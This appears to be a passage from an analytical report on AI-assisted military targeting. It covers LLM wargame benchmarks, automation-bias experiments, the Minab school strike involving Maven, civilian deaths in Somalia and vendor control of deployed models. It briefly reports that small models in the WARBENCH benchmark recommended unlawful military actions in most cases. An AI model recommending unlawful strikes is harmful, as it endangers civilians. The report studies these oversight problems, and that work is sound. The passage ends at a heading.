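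*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to military planning. It gave nine models 136 situations based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and asked for a recommended action. Experts in military law annotated each situation. The leading commercial models mostly recommended lawful actions, but small models meant for portable computers recommended unlawful ones in nearly 70 percent of cases. Asking models to write out their reasoning first reduced violations.

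Li and colleagues also removed 20 to 80 percent of the tactical information from the situations, and the models' performance fell sharply. This is probably the most useful of these findings for document analysis, because a summary that omits relevant facts also leaves the next model with incomplete information.

### From simulations to staff work

These results don't predict how often a model in a headquarters would recommend nuclear weapons or an attack on a hospital. The models in Payne's games played national leaders trying to win, and he calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. A staff officer is more likely to ask a model to compare three routes or summarise an order. The most likely error is also different. Drinkall's models picked targets that were listed as civilian, whereas a planner at Velmora would see the words "ammunition depot", so even a model that always obeyed the law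 could recommend that strike.

How easily the advice changes probably matters more for staff work. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running the same prompt again, changed the models' decisions. Planning staffs nearly always work to a deadline, and two officers rarely phrase a question the same way. A headquarters could easily test for this by asking the model the same planning question ten times, varying the wording and whether there is a deadline. If the recommended plan changed, the staff would know not to rely on a single answer.

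The differences between models also matter because the Pentagon can replace the model inside MSS without changing the screens or procedures. Neither Drinkall nor Payne tested Grok, which now runs in MSS. Their experiments also had no officer who could reject the models' choices before they took effect.

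## How people check what the system produces

Suppose the software labels the compound at Velmora an ammunition depot and an officer doubts it. She can open the underlying records and see that the description dates from 2014. She can compare the description with other sources, such as the aid agency's list of warehouses, or ask the analyst which reports he read. If she still isn't satisfied, she can reject the item or send it for target vetting.

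Opening the sources can reveal an old date or a "possibly" that the software left out, but it won't reveal an error in the source if the software has repeated it accurately. A second source can expose that error if it is independent of the first. At Velmora it wasn't, because the description in Record B was copied from Record A. Rejecting the item protects the warehouse for the moment, but the software may propose it again the next day unless somebody also corrects the record.

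### Checking and approving

Checking means finding out whether the evidence supports a conclusion, while approving means deciding to act on it. A commander can approve a target that nobody has checked, and can refuse one that passed every check if the attack would kill too many people or the aircraft are needed elsewhere.

SIGNAL Media interviewed Mimran, an Israeli specialist in military technology and law who has taken part in deliberations on targets that a system had located. A team of experts weighed the value of the intelligence, the risks, the military gain and the legality of the attack. The article describes the Gospel as a tool whose recommendations commanders may disregard, but it doesn't report how often they do. That figure would be hard to interpret, because a low rejection rate could mean that the software is good or that the checks are weak.

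Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers may approve tools they do not trust. An approval leaves a clear record because someone clicks a button, but checking may leave none. Unless the software logs which documents the reviewer opened, an investigator can't tell later whether she looked at any.

### Images and summaries

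When a vision model puts a box labelled "lorry" on a photograph, the label and the evidence are on the same screen. A reviewer can see at a glance whether the box contains a lorry, and she may notice another that the model missed. She can also see if the picture is blurred.

The evidence for a summary is in the source documents. An analyst can check the summary's claims by following its citations, which is slow, but the citations won't reveal an omission. If a summary of 50 reports leaves out an aid agency, she can discover this only if she already knows about the agency or reads all 40,000 words of the reports, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

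*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three ways of checking a language model's answer against a document. Some people had only the document, others also had the passages a search ranked highest, and others also had a language model's explanation. For complex answers such as lists and summaries, people were less accurate with either aid than with the document alone, although the paper calls this only a numerical difference. One likely reason is that the support for a summary is spread over many passages, so a few of them can't confirm it or show what is missing.

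### Automation bias

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, for example by accepting "ammunition storage" although the photograph shows sacks of flour. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the software did not flag it. A planner used to seeing a warning whenever two records conflict may take the absence of a warning at Velmora to mean no conflicting record exists.

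*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gives the example of two accidents in 2003 that involved Patriot air-defence systems and killed three people. An error in an automated aid set off the failures, and units habitually left the system on its automatic settings.

The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, where people reject a machine's advice even when they have good reason to rely on it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin give the example of the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

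People are particularly likely to skip independent checks when their mental workload is high, according to research by Parasuraman and Manzey summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). More accurate software can make this worse. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

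### Experiments with aircraft identification

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

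Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. After advice from the algorithm, those with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of switching, compared with 25 percent for people with some background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge encourages overconfidence in AI. The switching rates alone aren't enough to show this, because people should switch when the advice is right. More persuasively, among people who had done badly during practice, those with the most AI background used the advice correctly almost 70 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for those with the least.

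In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 percent. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates were about 8 and 18 percent.

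Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure probably overstates how much the groups distrusted the advice. According to the paper, the analysis covers only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. However, 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, 44 percent of them with advice from the algorithm. That makes about 519 trials, and the analysis has 516, so it seems to include nearly every trial, even those in which the cadet's first answer was right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

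West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, so the comparison is encouraging for training, but nobody assigned people to receive that training or not. The cadets had also scored 77 percent in practice, while the others scored 52 percent, hardly better than guessing. The cadets took the test three years after the others, when AI was more familiar. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training made the difference. They did not test errors of omission, since participants never had to notice something without a prompt.

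Some participants read that the aid had "undergone extensive testing and training", while others read that it was still in testing. Cadets switched answers in 8.5 percent of cases with the first description and 4.6 percent with the second, but the comparison group hardly reacted to the difference. The description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so responding to it couldn't have improved the cadets' answers, even though their response sounds sensible. In a headquarters, such a label is useful only if the testing was real and resembled current conditions.

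### Experiments with military personnel

The largest experiment with military personnel found the opposite of automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a targeting aid and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians might die. Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that more detailed information removed the difference, but he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

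This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to a machine, but weaker evidence about how well they check its recommendations, because the reported result is people's willingness to approve a strike, and a detailed explanation can make even a wrong recommendation more convincing. People who know they are being studied may also be more careful than they would be weeks into a war.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested whether 81 Australian trainee officers made correct decisions about when to shoot. Each officer watched 12 video clips and was asked to shoot only if a person showed hostile intent. Some clips had correct labels of the kind a vision model produces, some had wrong labels and some had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the officers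 decided correctly. But in one set of clips, they were much less likely to decide correctly when the person carried a camera than when the person carried a rifle.

Participants may have ignored the labels because the researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong, and because they could see the object for themselves. A staff officer reading a summary of 10,000 reports does not see the evidence directly, so this result is probably a poor guide to how she would treat the summary. With only 81 participants, the study could also have missed a small effect.

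*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes a survey in which officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rated their trust in imaginary military technologies, each with a different mix of features. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 usable ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technologies and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when a human kept some control and 0.59 when the technology was fully autonomous. The number of civilian deaths had the largest effect, and trust fell to 0.47 at the highest number.

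These answers suggest that senior officers want to base their trust on performance, but Lushenko didn't observe anyone checking an output. He also surveyed nearly 500 cadets in university officer training, who were more trusting and more willing to accept inaccurate technology, particularly when it contributed a lot to the mission. So being young and familiar with computers doesn't guarantee the caution that Kahn and colleagues found at West Point.

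### Explanations, citations and deciding first

Research on language models helps show why explanations have such different results. *To Believe or Not To Believe* found that a language model's explanations made people trust the AI more and miss errors. Passages from the document had the opposite effect and tended to make people rely on the AI too little. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Overreliance was lower when the AI gave citations or when a wrong explanation contradicted itself.

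*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations seem to reduce overreliance when checking an answer is much easier than working it out. A note saying "type copied from a 2014 record" would meet that condition, because the officer can open the record in seconds, whereas a fluent paragraph on why the site is probably a depot would not.

The same research found that people rely less on a machine if they have to decide before they see its answer. An officer could look at the photograph of the compound and write down what she thinks it is before the software shows its label. This works for a single building but not for a summary of 10,000 reports, where she has no view to write down. She could, however, list the questions a good summary must answer, such as who uses the site now, and then check which ones this summary leaves unanswered.

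*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that requiring constant checking burdens users, while an interface that only signals that an answer has sources may falsely reassure them. For example, users may trust an answer because it has a row of citations, even if nobody opens them.

None of these experiments involved intelligence analysts checking a language model's summary of intelligence reports. The US Air Force treats how to check such summaries as unresolved. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an intelligence staff asks researchers how to verify that the summaries are objective and traceable to their sources, and also calls the ability to summarise quickly too powerful to pass up.

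### How much time a reviewer has

One person reviewing 1,000 items in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. Twenty people working in parallel for the same 24 hours would have 50 items each and about 29 minutes per item. More realistically, if the twenty worked in three shifts, about seven would be on duty at a time. The last column of the table is based on reviewers reading 240 words a minute and doing nothing else.

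| Reviewers on duty | Time per item | Words each could read per item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | about 350 |
| 7 | about 10 minutes | about 2,400 |
| 20 | about 29 minutes | about 6,900 |

One reviewer could read less than half of an 800-word report in the time available for each item. Seven reviewers could read three reports per item, and twenty could read eight or nine. If every item needed two independent checks, the time available for each check would halve.

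The table's figures are only arithmetic. Neither the number of reviewers nor the time spent on preparation is public for the first day of the war with Iran, when American forces struck more than 1,000 targets by CSIS's count. Staff had much more time than the table suggests to review any targets they prepared before the war, but the facts could change before the strike, and somebody would then have to check the target again. Targets that emerge during the fighting don't allow that extra time. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that Central Command used MSS to get information to senior commanders within minutes, when it had previously taken hours or days.

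Shereshevsky illustrates the change in volume by comparing a human-led process that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 in a day. At that pace, a staff would have about 180 times as many targets to review. It would have to leave most of them unreviewed unless it added people or spent less time on each target.

Kahn and colleagues think that reports that Israeli officers reviewed Lavender's suspects in seconds were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post article, they attribute the way the army used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders accepted. If so, a more careful reviewer might have changed little, because the army had already decided how much uncertainty to tolerate. They say more generally that if an organisation tells staff in its procedures to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, the fault lies with the organisation and not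 with the operator's psychology.

Reviewers can spend more time checking outputs where a mistake would have worse consequences. Wood and colleagues point out that software for processing intelligence and software for recommending targets can make the same mistake, but that it matters more in a recommendation. A reviewer might therefore spend ten seconds checking a label on a background map but an hour checking the same label on a proposed target.

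### The case for machine help

Software does not tire, so it applies the same procedure to the last report of a night shift as to the first. An article in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, argues that software's ability to process many documents also frees analysts to question the quality and biases of their sources. Software can also record each step. Few analysts record everything they read and discarded, so a reviewer could learn more about how the software reached a conclusion than about how a colleague did. Another article in The Cipher Brief proposes that analytic standards should cover the data given to a model, the prompts and the reasons for choosing that model.

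A common concern about human review is that people check less as they come to trust the software. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as moving parts of the judgement into the system. In an article on generative AI, the CIA (2026) writes that older technology mostly gave analysts more data, but language models also produce hypotheses and narratives. A reviewer who starts from a finished narrative about a depot may look for evidence about it and never ask whether it is a depot. Dobos and colleagues also warn that people who hand over difficult decisions for long enough may lose the ability to make them, and that sharing the blame with a machine makes it tempting to hand them over.

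Even conscientious reviewers can come to trust the system more over time. If 1 percent of items are wrong and a reviewer checks 50 in a day, there is a 61 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰) that none of those 50 contains an error. After several days without an error, few reviewers would still open every source with the same suspicion.

The legal journal JUSTICE recommends simulations that teach commanders to recognise when a system behaves abnormally, and procedures that encourage critical use. It reports that the Israeli military does this. A staff could also add known errors to the daily queue and remove them before anyone acts on them. Reviewers would then see errors more often, and the staff would learn what share they catch. If reviewers caught 60 percent of the planted errors, and real ones were equally hard to spot, they would miss about four of the ten wrong items in every 1,000.

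## What is known about civilian harm

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military still listed the site as a naval facility, and nobody who handled that record before the launch corrected it. The target had gone through Maven, and the strike is the best-documented case of serious civilian harm in which the platform had a part. Maven's part in other strikes is much less clear, although a study of Somalia compares civilian deaths before and after the first Maven software arrived there.

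### What public evidence shows about Minab

Commercial satellite images show that in 2013 the school and a base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) were part of the same compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Bloomberg's investigation of the strike, which the Los Angeles Times ran in September as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, dates the completed walls and entrances to 2017 and describes a 2018 image with brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

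The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran gives the fullest account of the attack. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (YAC News, 2026) quotes the mission's report at length. The missiles struck between 10.30 and 11.30 in the morning, during the school week. Investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring naval base. The first missile to hit the school struck the lower floor. Children then moved to the upper floor, which the second missile struck shortly afterwards. The mission concluded that the building was "the intended point of impact", which means that someone had selected it as a target, whether or not they knew it was a school.

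There is also strong evidence that the missiles were American. The research group Bellingcat identified where a video of a missile diving into the compound was filmed. Weapons specialists identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which no other country in the war is known to have. Admiral Cooper of Central Command conceded on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). As of September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

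Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* reports that Cooper also told Congress in May the school was on an active IRGC cruise missile base. That is misleading at best, because the fence had stood for about ten years and the UN mission found no sign of military use at the school. Even if the neighboring base was a lawful target, that would not make the school a lawful target.

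Counts of the dead differ. By 10 March, Iranian health officials had reported more than 165 deaths, mostly of children under 12 (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). Later that month, the UN's human rights chief said that 168 pupils, teachers, staff and others had reportedly been killed (OHCHR, 2026, *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement*). Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, made up of 168 children and 14 adults (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*). The 168 may have been a total that was mistaken for the number of children.

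Later counts are lower and closer together. Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, while independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children, according to Shalev. (The prosecutor's categories add up to 155.) Amnesty International also gives a total of 156, including 120 schoolchildren, and the UN mission gives at least 156. These are probably the best figures available, though Amnesty and the mission may have relied on the prosecutor's list, in which case their agreement adds little evidence.

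### What unnamed officials say about the preparation

Most of what the public knows about the American side comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg and CNN. Some of Bloomberg's sources took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation, so they are well placed to know what it found. But they may also have views about who deserves the blame, and outsiders can't check their account against the investigation's report.

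By their account, the error began in the database, which still classified the site as an IRGC facility. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that had no link to MIDB, the official targeting database. The Los Angeles Times reported in June that people reviewed the building several more times over the following years without updating its record.

Targeting officials also used satellite images that were seven years old and did not show the school, according to a New York Times report cited in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. But an image from early 2019 should have shown walls that were complete by 2017. The images may have been older or less clear than the report suggests. Or they may have shown the walls and nobody understood what the walls meant, in which case newer images might not have helped.

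In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first attack, which left less time to finalise targets. The site went into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and was among those recommended for the first day. Bloomberg's sources did not say whether an algorithm ranked it highly or a person picked it. In earlier wars, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how each served the operation's aims. Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes.

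The officials said that some personnel at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven. Some expected it to flag stale or contradictory intelligence behind a target, though Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this. If the officials' account is right, these personnel showed automation bias.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has the main responsibility for the data, but said that people who use tools like Maven often come to understand them differently from what the contract provides. Palantir's reply is therefore compatible with the officials' account, since software can do everything its contract requires while its users believe it does more. Judging the company's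 share of responsibility would require knowing what it told those users in training and on screen.

CNN's sources put more of the blame on commanders. MIDB and its planned replacement, MARS, contained warnings that some of the information on targets in Iran was badly out of date. Cohen reports that senior commanders approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school, and two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". So the databases already contained the kind of warning that some staff expected from Maven. It is important to find out whether Maven displayed it. If it did, better software would probably not have saved the school, because people had already chosen to ignore the warning. If it did not, the fault lay partly in the connection between the databases and Maven.

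In March, before most of these details emerged, former military officials and others familiar with the campaign gave a different explanation in Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. They said the compound would have come from a target list that people had built over decades, whereas the military's AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. Human analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images and the public information about the school, which Reuters found even in Iranian business listings. They thought AI would probably not have made this mistake.

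They were probably right about where the error began, and later reporting supports them. But the claim about overreliance on Maven concerns a later step, when staff could still have caught the error. AI might well have found the school if it had compared every target with public listings. The site did go through Maven, but apparently nobody had set up such a comparison.

### Cuts to the civilian-harm teams

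In 2022 the Pentagon adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme. Its specialists map where civilians live and work, assess how many may be near a target and look for ways to attack it with less risk to civilians. SAN, citing ProPublica, reports that about 200 people once worked on the programme, around 30 of them at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of the programme. Bloomberg's sources put the cuts at roughly 90 percent of staff across several teams, leaving fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, although SAN reports that the command later refilled a few of the posts.

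None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Officials told Bloomberg that this was partly because of the cuts and partly because leaders had decided not to involve the group in planning. Such reviews had become routine, though they were never mandatory.

Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year. Some of them, such as the former adviser Wes Bryant, had worked in it and naturally think well of it. Bloomberg left open whether a review would have raised doubts about Minab. A map of civilian buildings around the base would very probably have included a school with its own entrance and a football pitch, but it is less certain that anyone would have had time to make one. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day. One specialist could have examined only a small fraction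 of them, and ten would have had over 100 each, so they would have needed to start weeks earlier or concentrate on targets near homes and schools.

### Checks added after the strike

Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, looking for anything that would disqualify the target and flagging inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many they had caught or missed, or how often they had raised false alarms. Some Central Command staff had thought Maven already performed a similar check. The later addition of these functions suggests that they were wrong about the software they had in February.

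A program can find a contradiction only between records it has access to. The new functions would not have found the 2019 remark unless somebody had connected the tool that contained it. In June the Los Angeles Times reported that at least two systems for recording remarks on images had historically not been linked to the targeting database, and that this was still causing problems.

That month the Pentagon introduced its own effort, which uses AI agents. It is similar to an automated check that compares targets with public sites such as Google Maps and sends any anomaly to a person. Such a check would have had a good chance of catching the Minab error, since the school appeared in public listings. It would be less useful where public maps are poor. An enemy could also label an ammunition store as a clinic, so a match should prompt a closer look rather than automatically remove the target.

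Even a fairly good check would leave some errors. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the software flags 8 of those 10 along with 5 percent of the other 990. Staff would then have about 58 targets to re-examine rather than all 1,000, and 8 of them would be real mistakes. But the two mistakes the software missed might get less attention than before, because they had passed an extra check.

The new functions don't help if commanders ignore the flags, as CNN's sources say they did in February. Requiring a named person to resolve the problem before anyone can approve a flagged target would probably do more to protect civilians than a better algorithm. No public account of the new functions mentions such a requirement.

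### The UN finding and the unreleased investigation

On 17 September the UN mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of an indiscriminate attack. In the mission's view, the United States was reckless, not just negligent, when it failed to update the intelligence and confirm that the building was a military target. The mission found that the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building (The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*).

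The mission interviewed 73 people for its report, which also covers Iran's repression of protesters, and used satellite images, videos and munitions analysis. It wrote to the US government three times and got no reply, according to Shalev. Its evidence is therefore much stronger on what the missiles hit than on what American commanders knew. CNN's account of the ignored warnings would support the finding of recklessness, but it rests on unnamed sources. The mission's standard of "reasonable grounds" is also lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, which a criminal court would normally require.

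The UN finding and Bloomberg's account differ on the intelligence used. According to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described an old classification of the site and did not mention a commander. Both accounts may be true, but they would require different remedies, because information about a person's location can go out of date within hours, while the record of the building had been wrong for years.

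The mission reached the same legal conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd that day, although Central Command has denied attacking the city. None of these accounts connects the Lamerd strike to Maven.

The Pentagon's own findings remain secret. An initial review concluded by early March that the United States was probably responsible. Cooper then appointed an Air Force general from outside his command to investigate, who submitted a report in April. Central Command kept it for further review. A US official told CNN that the delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

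In July Cohen reported that the military had also not ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment. The first two stages establish whether a strike hit and damaged its intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, examine all the relevant images and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said that omitting this stage was unprecedented for a strike of this importance. An official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. The sources also said Central Command had let only a handful of officers see the investigation's interviews, so commanders who were still ordering strikes on Iran could not learn from them.

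By mid-October, Hegseth's advisers had told some Pentagon staff that they planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials had told Bloomberg that the investigation had been all but complete for months, but the Pentagon's official position was that it was still under way. A provision in the House's defence policy bill would give the Pentagon 30 days after completion to send the report to the House Armed Services Committee, so the 30 days would not begin until the Pentagon called the investigation complete. The Senate's draft also sought to compel the report's release.

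More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth on 12 March what role AI, including Maven, played in identifying the school as a target. NDTV reports that the Pentagon declined to answer publicly because of the investigation.

Even less is known about the rest of the campaign. On 14 May Cooper told the Senate that there was one active civilian-casualty investigation "from the 13,629 munitions" (Hernandez, 2026, *US military still probing deadly attack on Iranian girls' school*). That figure counts active investigations, so it does not imply an error rate of one in 13,629. When a senator asked about a New York Times report that had verified damage to 22 schools, Cooper said the Pentagon had not investigated it.

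### Somalia before and after Maven

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a study of Somalia that The Intercept published with Airwars in November 2026, is the only study discussed here that looks for an effect across many strikes. It compares civilian deaths before and after December 2017, when Maven's computer vision arrived at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by American special forces. This was the early detection software, not today's command platform. The figures in the table come from a summary of the study, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from those figures.

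| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths roughly tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. Had deaths per strike stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

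The evidence that each strike became more dangerous is fairly weak. The proportions in the last row correspond to about 9 strikes before December 2017 and a little over 30 afterwards. If the real risk had not changed, a difference of this size would arise by chance roughly a quarter of the time. One or two very deadly strikes can also change the average number of deaths a lot.

Shabibi names several other possible causes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, American forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. These changes could easily explain the whole increase, even if Maven had no effect. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq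 and Somalia* describes a separate investigation of 884 air operations, also based on Airwars data, that linked civilian casualties to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm is acceptable.

The timing makes it possible to separate these causes, at least partly. American strikes in Somalia had already surged in April 2017, about eight months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period combines strikes under the old rules with strikes under the new ones. Comparing only those eight months with the period after December would hold the main rule change constant, but it would leave even fewer strikes to compare and would not remove the effect of the contractors.

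A rise in strikes would also be expected if Maven worked as intended, since its purposes included finding more targets and speeding up attacks. The software could then have contributed to more civilian deaths without making any single strike more dangerous. Shabibi does not claim to have shown this. Because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, he considers it almost impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The main finding is only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

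The accuracy figures in the article are low, but it is hard to infer civilian harm from them. According to Manson's book, the first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes below 10 percent. Somalia may have been an exception, because developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. The type of error also matters, because a model that misses most vehicles leads to fewer strikes, while one that mistakes farm lorries for military ones could lead to more.

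The study would be impossible with official casualty figures. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. Yet the command's internal documents listed seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. Airwars's figures are also uncertain, because it counts alleged strikes and minimum deaths, but they are much more useful than an official count so close to zero.

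### The case that AI can protect civilians

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. In November 2026, the company made civilian protection a focus of its message to Washington. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) connects this message to the political challenge the company faces in a divided Washington. Palantir benefits if politicians believe the claim, but its motives do not determine whether the claim is true.

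Many mistaken strikes result from old records, wrong identification or a failure to notice people near the target. Software could help with all three. It can compare new satellite images with old ones, list the schools and clinics around a target and re-examine thousands of records every night, which no staff could do. Some of this hardly requires AI, since an ordinary database query can list every target whose latest image is more than two years old. If the software also saves staff time, they can spend it on the doubtful cases.

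In Iran, however, the time saved seems to have gone into attacking more targets. If better software cut the average number of civilian deaths per strike by a quarter but let a military carry out twice as many strikes, total civilian deaths would still rise by half (0.75 × 2 = 1.5). Palantir could then truthfully say that strikes had become safer for civilians even as Airwars truthfully said that more civilians were dying. A fair test has to count both deaths per strike and total deaths.

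The new checks in Maven would be the easiest part to test. Independent testers could mix old target records that later proved wrong with correct ones and give the software only the information available at the time. They could then measure how many errors it finds and how many correct targets it wrongly flags. Minab would be a poor test case, because the developers built the checks in response to it and already know the answer.

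To test how AI affects civilian harm in real strikes, researchers would need a record of which strikes used it and for what, and a count of civilian harm from someone other than the force that carried them out. The strikes should also fall under the same rules of authorisation and involve similar kinds of targets. Researchers would need about 600 strikes with the software and 600 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 14 percent in the share of strikes that harm civilians. There were far too few strikes in Somalia, but there were probably enough in the Iran campaign if the military kept the records. American forces had used 13,629 munitions there by Cooper's count in May. Researchers would also want to know how often Maven or the databases had shown a warning about a target and what the commander did next.

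## Who controls the software and the models inside it

A headquarters that uses the Maven Smart System depends on several suppliers. Palantir makes the platform, which holds the joined records, the map and the access rules. Other companies make the language models that the platform uses to search or summarise text. Both run on secure computers, which may belong to the government or a cloud company. The table shows how control over such a system is usually divided.

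| Layer | Who can change it | If the supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The vendor writes new versions; the customer sets up data, accounts and rules | The installed version may keep working, without repairs or new functions |
| Language model on the customer's computers | The developer trains a successor; the customer decides whether to install it | The installed copy keeps working but becomes outdated |
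| Language model on the developer's servers | The developer, at any time | Answers stop at once |
| Computers | Whoever owns or runs them | Everything on them stops |

The best public evidence on the second row comes from a lawsuit over Claude, Anthropic's language model. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see what users ask. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. These facts come mostly from Anthropic's own declarations, but the government did not rebut them.

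### Replaceable models in MSS NATO

NATO's Joint Warfare Centre says MSS NATO supports any AI model. The centre names models from France's Mistral and America's Meta and says more will follow. If one supplier withdrew, staff could in principle send the same requests to another company's model. NATO would be safer still if it kept copies of the models on its own computers, because it could keep using them whatever the supplier did.

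Connecting a new model is probably easier than testing it. The new model may omit different facts, cite its sources differently or decline requests that the old one accepted, so somebody has to repeat the tests. If a headquarters had 30 tools that used a language model and checked 100 answers from each, at five minutes per answer, the 3,000 checks would take 250 hours.

The platform itself is much harder to replace. A headquarters could copy its tables into another product, but it would have to rebuild the ontology's links, the access rules and every app that depends on them. Each addition, such as Transportation Command's tools or the Marine Corps' reporting app, makes switching more expensive. Mistral's and Meta's models both run inside Palantir's software, so being able to choose between them does not reduce NATO's dependence on Palantir.

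### Anthropic's two restrictions

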